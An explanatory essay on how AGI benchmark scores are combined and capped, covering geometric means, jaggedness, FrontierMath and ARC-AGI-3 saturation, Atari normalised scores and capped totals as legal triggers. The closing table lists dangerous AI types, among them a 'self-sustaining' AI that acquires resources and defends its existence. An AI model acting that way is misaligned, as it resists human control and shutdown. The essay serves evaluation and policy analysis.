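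The result also depends on how finely the scorer divides the abilities. When Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19. Almost all of this drop comes from GPT-5 scoring zero on the card-sorting test, which is worth one point out of ten. Fourati concludes that even 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But a rule that lets one small subtest wipe out most of a domain's score would also give many capable people very low scores.

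Fourati's second example has no zeros, and the penalty is much smaller. He combines the results of 17 public benchmarks for four models, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67 on the area measure and about 72 on a plain average. These percentages count correct answers or completed tasks, with no human reference, so 67 doesn't mean 67 percent of human level. He warns that no such figure can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities.

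He supports the area measure by noting that its results are close to scores on two difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 got between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of language reasoning questions. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions, so two matches could easily be a coincidence. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test long-term memory, the domain that most lowers GPT-5's area measure.

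The better argument for a strict average is that complex work often needs several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Fourati adds evidence that working memory and processing speed can limit people's reasoning.

However, strengths sometimes do make up for weaknesses. A system with unreliable recall can look up facts with a search engine, but that helps less when it has to remember last week's conversation with a particular customer. How much compensation a score should allow therefore depends on the work. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated interactions between people, but they say that researchers still need to test these links. Until someone does, there is no strong empirical basis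 for choosing a particular value of p.

Fourati recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside his area measure, and says that no single figure can fully capture general intelligence.

### Shape without height

Another way to detect an uneven system is to measure its unevenness directly with Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index. The index is zero for any uniform profile, so on its own it can't distinguish a system that is uniformly worse than people from one that is uniformly far better.

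To apply it to the invented profiles, suppose that the human reference is an average person and that the human standard deviation is a quarter of the average in every domain. A ratio of 0.5 is then two standard deviations below average, and a ratio of 1.5 is two above. With results clipped at three standard deviations either way, the profiles look like this:

| Profile | Average, in standard deviations | Jaggedness index |
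|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | −1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2 |

Profiles A, B and D have the same jaggedness, and A and E have the same average, but no two profiles share both. Morris and colleagues report both measures for the Google models in their example. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the average rose from 0.49 to 1.38 and jaggedness fell, so the newer model became smoother by improving.

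Clipping still hides most of C's strength. C would have the same two numbers if its five best domains were only 1.75 times better than human, because that level is already three standard deviations above average.

A similar problem arises in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a way to check whether AGI scores are stable. The method retests a system under changed conditions and calculates the correlation between the old and new profiles. A high correlation means that the system's strengths and weaknesses have stayed in the same domains. But the correlation is still perfect if every score falls by half, as the paper notes, so the method also measures the change in level, with more weight for central abilities such as reasoning. C and E would also have a perfect correlation if they were strong in the same domains.

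### What "ten times human" assumes

The profiles only make sense if a system can be five or ten times as good as a person. For some abilities, this has a plain meaning. Reading speed has a true zero and equal units, so a system that reads 2,500 words a minute with full understanding is ten times as fast as a person who reads 250. The same goes for the number of items a system can hold in memory or the time it takes to finish a job. Burnell and colleagues, who want evaluators to measure response speed separately from the ten cognitive areas, compare a system that fixes a software bug in one minute with one that takes six hours, a 360-fold difference in speed.

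A ratio to human performance is harder to interpret for test accuracy. People average 64.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so even a perfect score is only 1.56 times the human average, and a ratio of 5 is impossible. The ratio also depends on whether the scorer counts correct answers or mistakes. If a person gets 95 percent of answers right and a system gets 99.5 percent, the system has 1.05 times as many correct answers but one tenth as many mistakes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more informative in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

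Ability estimates from item response theory, the statistical models described earlier, have an arbitrary zero, so differences between them are meaningful but ratios are not. If a person's ability is 1 and a system's is 2, moving the zero down by one unit changes the values to 2 and 3 without changing anyone's predicted answers. The difference is still one unit, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5.

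Human standard deviations have a similar advantage, since they don't need a true zero. Unlike ratios, they show how unusual a result would be for a person. A score 1.5 times the average could be common for an ability that varies widely among people, but higher than anyone's for one that hardly varies. Standard deviations don't show how much more a system can accomplish, though, and like ratios, they don't work for tasks that no person can do.

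The human side of the comparison is also unstable. Besides the question of which human to use, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that nobody has agreed on the tasks, how to combine abilities, or the resources each side may use. Resources can greatly change how many times better than a human a system appears. Someone with a week and a computer may match a system that would be ten times better than them in a one-hour test without a computer. The paper concludes that human-level intelligence is a "sociological comparison" that can't support a theoretical definition of AGI. Practical measurement doesn't need such a definition. An evaluator can fix the sample, the tasks, the time and the tools, and the resulting ratio will be meaningful only under those conditions.

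Human performance also rises as people get better tools and textbooks. *From AGI to ASI* points out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. The paper therefore limits the humans in its comparison to the technology of 2010. To meet its standard, a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with that technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The standard uses a multiple only for speed, where a multiple makes sense, and otherwise requires only that the system do better than the experts.

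*From AGI to ASI* lists perfect copying among the advantages of digital systems. Ten copies of a system that matches one translator can translate ten books while the translator finishes one, but their translations will be no better than the translator's. The system therefore counts as ten times human if the scorer measures output, but not if the scorer measures quality.

Most of the uncapped results above depend on these choices. If C's five strong domains were at 9 instead of 10, its uncapped mean would be 475 and it would rank below B. The capped total avoids this problem above the human reference, which is part of the case for a cap. The tie between A and B requires only that B be at least as good as the reference in every domain, so nobody has to decide whether B is twice or fifty times as good. The ties with D do need a meaningful scale below the reference, because they depend on 0.75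 being halfway between 0.5 and 1.

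## Two scores that stopped while ability kept rising

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics when they first graded it in October 2025. The domain gives two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic, one for algebra and one for probability. GPT-5 earned all ten, so later models cannot score higher.

One sample calculus question asks which value of k makes the integral of kxe^(−2x), from zero to infinity, equal to 1. A student in a first calculus course can work out that the answer is 4.

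### From 5 percent to 98 percent on harder mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run code before submitting an answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise.

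The best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). GPT-5 came out a month later, so nearly all of the rise in the table below happened while the mathematics part of the AGI score was already at its maximum.

| Model | Problem set | Tier 4 score (percent) |
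|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power, solved six problems. It failed almost nine in ten, although its model family has full marks in mathematics. The next three results come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last comes from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

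The first and last rows aren't strictly comparable, because many of the original problems had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the 43 that remain, two are public and 41 are private. Astra's 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

The corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise. At launch, a score of 5 percent meant two or three problems solved. Even if no model could have earned credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, two or three of the roughly 30 sound ones would be only 7 to 10 percent. The corrections could explain most of the rise only if the models of July 2025 would have solved the faulty problems once Epoch AI had fixed them, and those models solved few of the sound ones.

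The middle of the table is harder to interpret because the original set contained faulty problems. If those problems gave no credit, even a perfect solver would have scored only 60 to 65 percent on that set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would then be more than half of the maximum possible score, and part of the jump to GPT-5.5's 75 percent probably came from the corrections.

OpenAI's involvement is another reason for caution. The company funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25 percent of those it had shared, a difference Epoch AI doesn't consider statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent, although its developer, Anthropic, had no such access.

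If Astra has kept GPT-5's basic skills, the AGI score would give it the same ten points for mathematics, even though it has produced new results. OpenAI says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best known figure was 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

By September 12, 2026, AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 量子位 reported. The test has no human reference, so the ceiling this time comes from a lack of harder questions. The test also checks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit without a rigorous proof.

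Harder questions are available. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. It thus scored almost 98 percent on one mathematics test and 3 percent on another, and the AGI score's ten points are compatible with both results.

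### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

In mathematics, researchers needed a second test to see progress that the AGI score didn't show. ARC-AGI-3 is a clearer case because the runs that produced its capped scores also recorded performance above the cap.

The benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, and contains 135 small puzzle games. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal, and has to work them out by experimenting, then use them in increasingly difficult levels.

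The score depends on how many actions the AI system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. ARC Prize sets out the calculation in its scoring documentation:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline's number of actions by the system's number.
2. Square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 0.25 and one that takes 100 gets 0.01.
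3. Cap the level score at 1.15.
4. Average the levels of each game, using the level number as the weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths.
5. Limit the game score to the share of the weight that belongs to completed levels. A system that completes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficiently it played. A system that completes all five gets at most 100 percent.
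6. Average the game scores.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. To save money, ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as a person on a level. A system that finished at that point would get only 4 percent for the level, so being stopped there barely lowers its score on that level. But it also loses the chance to play the later levels, which carry more weight.

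The human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed the level. With an even number of players, ARC Prize takes the higher of the middle two counts. The baseline leaves out the many players who got stuck. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42 percent) solved the whole game. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. ARC Prize still describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", using the same two-person rule as in ARC-AGI-2.

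### Why first place could score less than 100

ARC-AGI-3 had a stricter rule when it came out in March 2026. It used the second-best of about ten players as the baseline and capped the score on each level at 1.00. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted at the time that beating the human baseline earned no bonus. This seemed to make little practical difference, since the best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent.

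In April ARC Prize changed both rules. It moved the baseline to the median player, partly to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, an early blind guess could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline near the best human result penalized players who guessed wrong. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score to 1.15, because some players had beaten the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still scored less than 100. One weak level lowered their average, and the old cap kept their strong levels from making up for it.

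For example, suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A player needs 25 actions on the third level but 10 on each of the others.

| | Ratio squared, no cap | Cap of 1.00 | Cap of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 (10 actions each) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Level 3 (25 actions) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Game score, in percent | 333 | 92.8 | 100 |
| Score of a player exactly at the baseline | 100 | 100 | 100 |

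Under the March cap, this player scored about 7 points less than someone who needed 20 actions on every level, despite finishing the game in 65 actions instead of 100. Under the April cap, the player's weighted average is 104.8, but the game score is limited to 100, so the two players tie.

The higher cap lets strong levels make up for weak ones, within limits. In a five-level game, a player who is far better than the baseline on the first four levels can use up to about 20 percent more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100. On the third level the allowance is about 58 percent. The cap applies to each game separately, so a strong result in one game can't offset a weak one in another.

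ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. An increase this small is expected when the leading systems are far below the cap, because the cap's size affects scores only once a system is about as efficient as people.

### Astra above the baseline

GPT-6 Astra reached that point five months after the revision. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on 55 semi-private games, which the organisation keeps off the public internet and uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

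| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the Standard harness, the effort setting changes Astra's score by as much as 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other, and the best comes from the third-highest setting. Extra reasoning may no longer help, or it may make Astra more efficient in ways that the cap hides, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

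Which score to use depends on the question. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* raises the objection that rival developers can't use the harness that produced the 99.9 percent score. OpenAI replies in a footnote that it changed two settings to match real-world use and did not target this benchmark. ARC Prize considers both results valid and plans to publish both kinds for future models. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. Astra can still gain more than 37 points on it, so the ceiling affects only scores from the other harness.

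ARC Prize also found that, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. It scored 98.6 on that run. A player who exactly matched the baseline on every level would score 100, despite typically needing about twice as many actions as Astra.

The missing 1.4 points equal about three quarters of one game out of 55. Failing to complete the last level in three seven-level games would lower the score by almost exactly that much. ARC Prize doesn't explain where Astra lost its points, so the loss could equally have come from a larger number of inefficient levels. Either way, weak results on a few levels lowered the score, while an advantage on 96 percent of the levels barely raised it.

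### What the score would be without a cap

ARC Prize hasn't published an uncapped score, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If 51.7 percent is the average of the savings on each level, Astra used on average 0.483 times as many actions as the baseline. If it had used that proportion on every level, each level would score (1/0.483)², or about 4.3. Uneven savings would make the average score higher. For example, if Astra used 0.2 times the baseline's actions on one level and 0.766 times on another, the mean proportion would still be 0.483, but the levels would score 25 and 1.7, an average of more than 13.

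Astra's uncapped score would therefore be at least about 430 percent, compared with 100 for the baseline player. This assumes that every level has equal weight and that Astra completed nearly all of them. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight, so the score would be lower if most of Astra's reduction in actions came on the early levels. The score could also be below 430 percent if the 51.7 percent compares total actions instead of averaging over levels, because a few very long levels could account for most of the reduction.

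It's unclear which games the comparison covers. ARC Prize identifies the scores as semi-private results but doesn't say whether the action figures come from the same games. This matters because the public games are easier. *Schema* (2026), a paper about AI agents that learn the rules of unfamiliar environments by writing programs, tested its agents on all 183 public levels. If Astra had beaten the baseline on 175 of these, the result would be 95.6 percent, and 176 would make it 96.2 percent, so the 96.0 percent figure can't describe the full public set. It could still describe only the public levels that Astra completed, if it completed 177 or fewer, but the semi-private games are the more likely source.

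An estimate of 430 percent also makes Astra's lead look larger than it is. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize systems that try moves at random, but above the baseline, squaring also means that a system using half as many actions gets four times the score. It is fairer to say that Astra is about twice as efficient as the median successful player. Even without a cap, the score couldn't rise forever, because every level has a shortest solution, and no later system could improve on one that found it immediately.

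ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, even after machines learned to solve the games. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test. According to Live Science, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch, suggesting that people may one day look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath can show whether Astra is AGI, because each measures a narrow range of abilities.

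Efficiency can also be measured by cost instead of by number of actions. The run that scored 98.6 cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. By cost, the median player is still far more efficient than Astra.

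## Why designers cap scores on purpose

ARC Prize raised the cap in ARC-AGI-3 from 1.00 to 1.15 but didn't remove it. Other designers have also kept caps for good reasons, though they know that caps hide differences between the strongest systems. A cap stops one extreme result from dominating an average. It also makes the total a test of breadth, because strength above the human level can't offset weakness below it. And a score of 100 percent always means that the system is at or above the human level on everything in the test.

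The history of AI on Atari video games is a good test of these reasons, because researchers there relied on uncapped averages for years.

### Averages in the thousands of percent

The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Researchers use it to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, here the points in the game. Averaging the points themselves makes little sense. As Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, points out, scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command run to 999,900. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score:

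human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The three quantities are the points earned by the AI agent, a player who presses buttons at random, and a human baseline player. Random play scores 0 and the baseline player scores 1, or 100 percent. The formula has no upper limit. In Alien, for example, random play gets 228 points and the baseline player 7,128, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using a model it has learned, got 56,835 points, for a score of about 820 percent.

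Most papers summarised an agent by its mean or median score over 57 games, and these averages rose for years. But Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) observed in DeepMind's blog post *Agent57* that performance on the hardest 5 percent of games had hardly changed since 2012. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first reward, so it rarely finds one by chance. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it.

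These failures did not show in the averages because some games allow scores much further above the baseline than others. MuZero scored 27,469 percent on Beam Rider but played Venture no better than at random. The Beam Rider score adds 482 percentage points to MuZero's mean over 57 games, so an agent with that score could play the other 56 games at random and still average almost five times the human level.

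In Skiing, the baseline player was already close to the best possible result, so a perfect run scores only about 108 percent. Going from random play to a perfect run would add less than 2 points to the mean, so anyone trying to raise an agent's average had little reason to work on the game.

Puigdomènech and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary agents and 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500 percent on eight tasks, 200 percent on four and 0 on the other eight. Agent B scores 150 percent on all 20. A has the higher mean, 240 against 150, and the higher median, 200 against 150, although it can't do eight of the tasks at all. If each score is capped at 100, A's mean falls to 60 and B's to 100.

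### Agent57 and the capped ranking

DeepMind built Agent57 to do well on every game. It trains a family of 32 strategies, ranging from very exploratory ones to ones that only pursue points, and a controller learns which to use as training goes on. In the accompanying paper, also called *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) (the same team, under the lead author's other surname) report a capped score alongside the usual averages:

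capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 1), 0)

This is the same clipping rule, but it also sets scores to zero when they are negative, meaning the agent did worse than random play. Badia and colleagues prefer this measure for judging general performance because it emphasises the games in which an agent is still below the human baseline.

The table below compares Agent57 with several earlier DeepMind agents. R2D2 has a short-term memory, and Never Give Up adds rewards for reaching unfamiliar parts of a game. The last column gives each agent's 5th-percentile score, which is roughly its score on its third-worst game.

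| Agent | Games above baseline | Capped mean (percent) | Mean (percent) | Median (percent) | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 100.0 | 4,766 | 1,933 | 116.7 |
| R2D2 with the controller | 54 | 96.9 | 5,462 | 2,358 | 93.3 |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 95.1 | 3,422 | 1,360 | 64.1 |
| R2D2 | 52 | 94.3 | 4,622 | 1,936 | 50.3 |
| MuZero | 51 | 89.9 | 4,999 | 2,041 | 0.03 |

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It ranks first on the capped mean, but third on the uncapped mean and fourth on the uncapped median. MuZero ranks second on both uncapped measures and last on the capped mean. Never Give Up ranks last on both uncapped measures but third on the capped mean.

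The second row, R2D2 with the controller, matters most for agent designers. It lacks the rewards for exploration, yet its mean is about 700 points higher than Agent57's. A team choosing by the mean or the median would have preferred it and might have dropped exploration, even though Agent57 beats people on three more games.

The uncapped ranking also changed between two versions of *Agent57*. The preprint gives MuZero a mean of 5,662 and a median of 2,382, both the highest. The published table lowers both figures and puts R2D2 with the controller first, though the text still describes MuZero as the leader. MuZero's capped mean is 89.92 in both versions. The revision seems to have affected only games that MuZero already played far above the baseline, where changes can't affect a capped score.

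The last few games took far more practice than the rest. Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. At 60 frames a second, that is about two and a half years of continuous play compared with 41 years. The capped mean rises when an agent improves on the hard games, while an uncapped mean would barely move.

Two years later, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) described an agent that also beat the baseline on every game, using only 390 million frames. It beat every baseline, so its capped mean is also 100. Researchers comparing the two agents had to use another measure, such as how much training each one needed.

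### How good was the human baseline?

By then, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) had objected in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that 100 percent was a low standard. They applied the same formula to human world records. The median record scored about 4,400 percent and the mean was about 99,300 percent. So on half the games, the record holder was at least 44 times as far above random play as the baseline player.

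Some papers describe the baseline player as a professional gamer, while Toromanoff and colleagues describe a beginner. Badia and colleagues accept that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, but still consider it a reasonable standard across the 57 games.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed replacing the baseline player's score with the world record. On Alien, where the record is 251,916 points, this lowers MuZero's result from 820 percent to about 22 percent. In their tests on 58 games with a registered record, Rainbow, a strong agent at the time, beat the record in three games, and Rainbow-IQN, their improved version, beat it in four. Rainbow-IQN's median score was 3.1 percent, so on half the games it covered at most about 3 percent of the distance from random play to the record.

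Toromanoff and colleagues kept a cap, but only for games in which a good agent can play forever. In such games, the score mostly reflects how long the researchers let the agent continue. In Atlantis, an agent that never dies gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. The researchers removed the usual time limit, because people had set their records over several hours, and capped scores in these endless games at 200 percent of the record when calculating the mean. The cap makes sense here because a larger multiple would reveal little about the agent's skill. Fan's later review gives the 200 percent cap as a rule for every game, which is harder to justify.

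The number of broken records then grew quickly:

- Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, reported 22 records, with a mean of 9,620 percent on the old human-normalised scale. They still thought that truly superhuman Atari agents were a long way off.
- Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Learnable Behavior Control*, reported 24 records and a mean of 10,078 percent.

These counts aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. For example, Fan recommends a 30-minute limit, under which Rainbow beat only one record.

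Even so, an agent that averaged 100 times the baseline player's score still trailed the best human in more than half of the games. This is a serious objection to calling an agent superhuman because it beats the baseline, but a weaker one to capping, since designers can change where they set 100 percent without removing the cap.

Raising the reference score to the human world record doesn't solve the problem of extreme results either. According to Fan's review, Agent57 averaged 126 percent when normalised by world records, and Fan and Xiao's agent averaged 154 percent, yet at least 35 of the 57 records remained unbroken. The original Atari averages had the same problem with a much lower reference.

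In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) recommend dividing each game's score by the world record, capping the result at 1 and taking the mean across games. They compared four ways of averaging and found that the choice affected which agent looked better. Rainbow beats IQN, a related agent, on both the mean (9.12 against 8.85) and the median when scores are normalised by the baseline player, but IQN is ahead when they are normalised by world records (0.21 against 0.17).

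Clipping at the record made no difference to those two agents at the precision reported, but it lowered the average of Hafner and colleagues' own, stronger agent from 0.44 to 0.28. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports larger drops for a later version of that agent, from 74 to 38 percent, and for MuZero, from 66 to 34. Almost half of each agent's unclipped average came from performance above the record. The baseline player averages 13 percent on this scale, so a cap at the record still leaves a lot of room to distinguish agents that would all score 100 under the older cap.

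World records have drawbacks as a reference. Hafner and colleagues had to fill in plausible values for two of their 55 games because nobody had registered a record. Records can also rise, so a researcher has to use the records from a set date to keep 100 percent meaning the same thing.

### Could another summary do the same job?

The two imaginary agents make it easy to compare a cap with its alternatives. The logarithmic row below takes log₂(1 + x) of each score x, where 1 is human level, then averages the results and converts the average back to a percentage.

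| Summary | Agent A (percent) | Agent B (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240 | 150 |
| Median | 200 | 150 |
| Logarithmic average | 155 | 150 |
| Mean, each score capped at 300 | 160 | 150 |
| Mean, each score capped at 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Mean, each score capped at 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 150 |
| Highest score | 500 | 150 |

Extreme results don't distort the median, which would be the same whether A's best scores were 500 or 50,000 percent. But the median is a poor test of breadth, because a median of 100 percent means only that the agent reaches human level in about half of the games. With 57 games, the median is the 29th score, so an agent could fail 28 games completely without affecting it. Hafner and colleagues reject the median for this reason, and add that the computing time spent on those games is wasted. Fan worries that researchers could tune an agent for the games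 near its median.

Unlike a cap, a logarithmic scale would still show that 27,469 percent is better than 5,000 percent, while greatly reducing the influence of the higher score. With log₂(1 + x), a game at human level counts as 1 and MuZero's result on Beam Rider counts as about 8, instead of 275. One such result could still offset complete failure in seven other games, and A narrowly stays ahead of B. Even on this scale, an average of 100 percent wouldn't guarantee that the agent can do everything a person can.

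Raising the cap creates a similar problem, because a higher cap lets an agent's strong results hide more of its weak ones. With a cap of 200 percent, B gets credit for being better than human and still finishes ahead of A, but an agent that scored 200 percent on half the tasks and zero on the rest would average 100 percent. Any cap above 275 percent puts A back ahead of B.

Hafner and colleagues' method avoids this trade-off by raising the reference as well as the cap. An agent still has to match the reference on every game to reach 100, and the scale can distinguish agents anywhere between the baseline player and the record. But this only postpones the ceiling, since MuZero is already at about 500 percent of the record in Assault.

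Reporting the lowest and highest scores separately serves two of the three purposes of a cap. The lowest score reveals weaknesses that the highest score alone would hide, and a lowest score of at least 100 percent means the same as a capped total of 100. The highest score also preserves some of the information that a cap discards, although an endless game or a weak baseline player can inflate it.

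The lowest score is less useful for measuring progress. Never Give Up and MuZero have almost the same lowest score, because each plays one game about as badly as random (Surround for Never Give Up, Venture for MuZero). Both also beat the baseline on 51 games. But their capped means are 95.1 and 89.9, which imply that on the six games where each trails the baseline player, Never Give Up averages about 53 percent and MuZero about 4 percent.

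A capped mean is worth keeping alongside other measures. In the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues print it in the same table as the mean, the median and several percentiles, and give the score for every game in an appendix. Fan is right that a capped score can't show how good an agent is at a game it has mastered, but readers can look that up in the appendix.

A cap is most useful for checking whether a system still lacks any human ability. A total below 100 means something is missing, and the size of the gap shows roughly how much. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted an AGI score to show this, which an uncapped average could not do. The result still depends on which human the designers chose for comparison. In 2020, the baseline player could not beat Agent57 on any game, but the record holders could still beat it on most of them.

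## What a capped total misses when it is used as a trigger

The Atari researchers used a capped mean to find out what their agents still couldn't do. A regulator who wants to prevent harm needs to know what a system can do and how dangerous that is. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for every model with an AGI score of 95 or more. A short argument suggests that this law would sometimes go wrong:

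1. A trigger that depends only on the total gives the same answer for any two systems with the same total.
2. Two systems that differ only above the human reference have the same capped total.
3. Some dangers depend on ability above the human reference.

A harmless system and a dangerous one can have the same capped total, so a law that uses the total as a trigger misclassifies at least one of them. Systems that differ only in ability above the human reference always tie, because scores are capped there. The argument therefore holds only if some dangers depend on ability above that reference.

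The mistake depends on the score at which the two systems tie. If both score 80, the law requires nothing of either, so the dangerous one can go without safeguards. If both score 100, the law requires the same of both, and the score gives no basis for requiring more of the dangerous one.

In the extreme case invented earlier, a system at ten times the human level in five domains and half the human level in the other five scores 75, so the law doesn't apply to it. The law does apply to a system that only matches people in every domain, because that system scores 100. Writing the ten domain scores into the law would show that the first system is uneven, but not how far it exceeds the human level, because each domain score is capped at 10.

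### How much skill does a danger need?

Many dangers depend on ability above that of a well-educated adult, the AGI score's human reference, because most dangerous skills are rare. The score's biology questions stop at the level of a school exam for college credit, and its mathematics stops at calculus. A virologist knows far more biology than that, and a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their networks, knows things the test doesn't cover at all. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised professional know-how. The score therefore cannot detect a danger that requires only a competent professional's skill.

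If the reference were an expert in each field, the score would keep rising until a system matched a good professional. The argument would then depend on dangers that require more skill than any professional has, and there is much less evidence about those.

Other dangers need only ordinary human ability in large quantities. A person of average charm can run a romance scam on only a few victims at a time, while an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once. Removing the cap wouldn't reveal this danger, because the score measures the ability of one copy regardless of how many are running. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. The model's AGI score would stay the same, but a fixed budget would pay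 for about 4,000 times as many copies. The estimate extrapolates recent trends, some of which go back only a few years.

| What the danger requires | Example | Would an uncapped score register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill, in many fast copies | Thousands of scam conversations at once | Only the speed of one copy |
| Expert skill | Breaking into a well-defended company network | Only if the test has hard enough questions on the subject |
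| More skill than any expert has | Outperforming an entire research field | Only if the test has questions that no person can answer |

Removing the cap would not be enough to make the AGI score a trigger for hacking ability, because none of the ten domains tests hacking. An uncapped score might reflect some of the underlying ability, such as better reasoning, but it would not measure hacking itself, so a regulator would have to add a new test.

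### Dangerous systems that may come before AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some important kinds of AI to arrive before or after AGI. They define six besides AGI itself:

| Type | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
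| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence |
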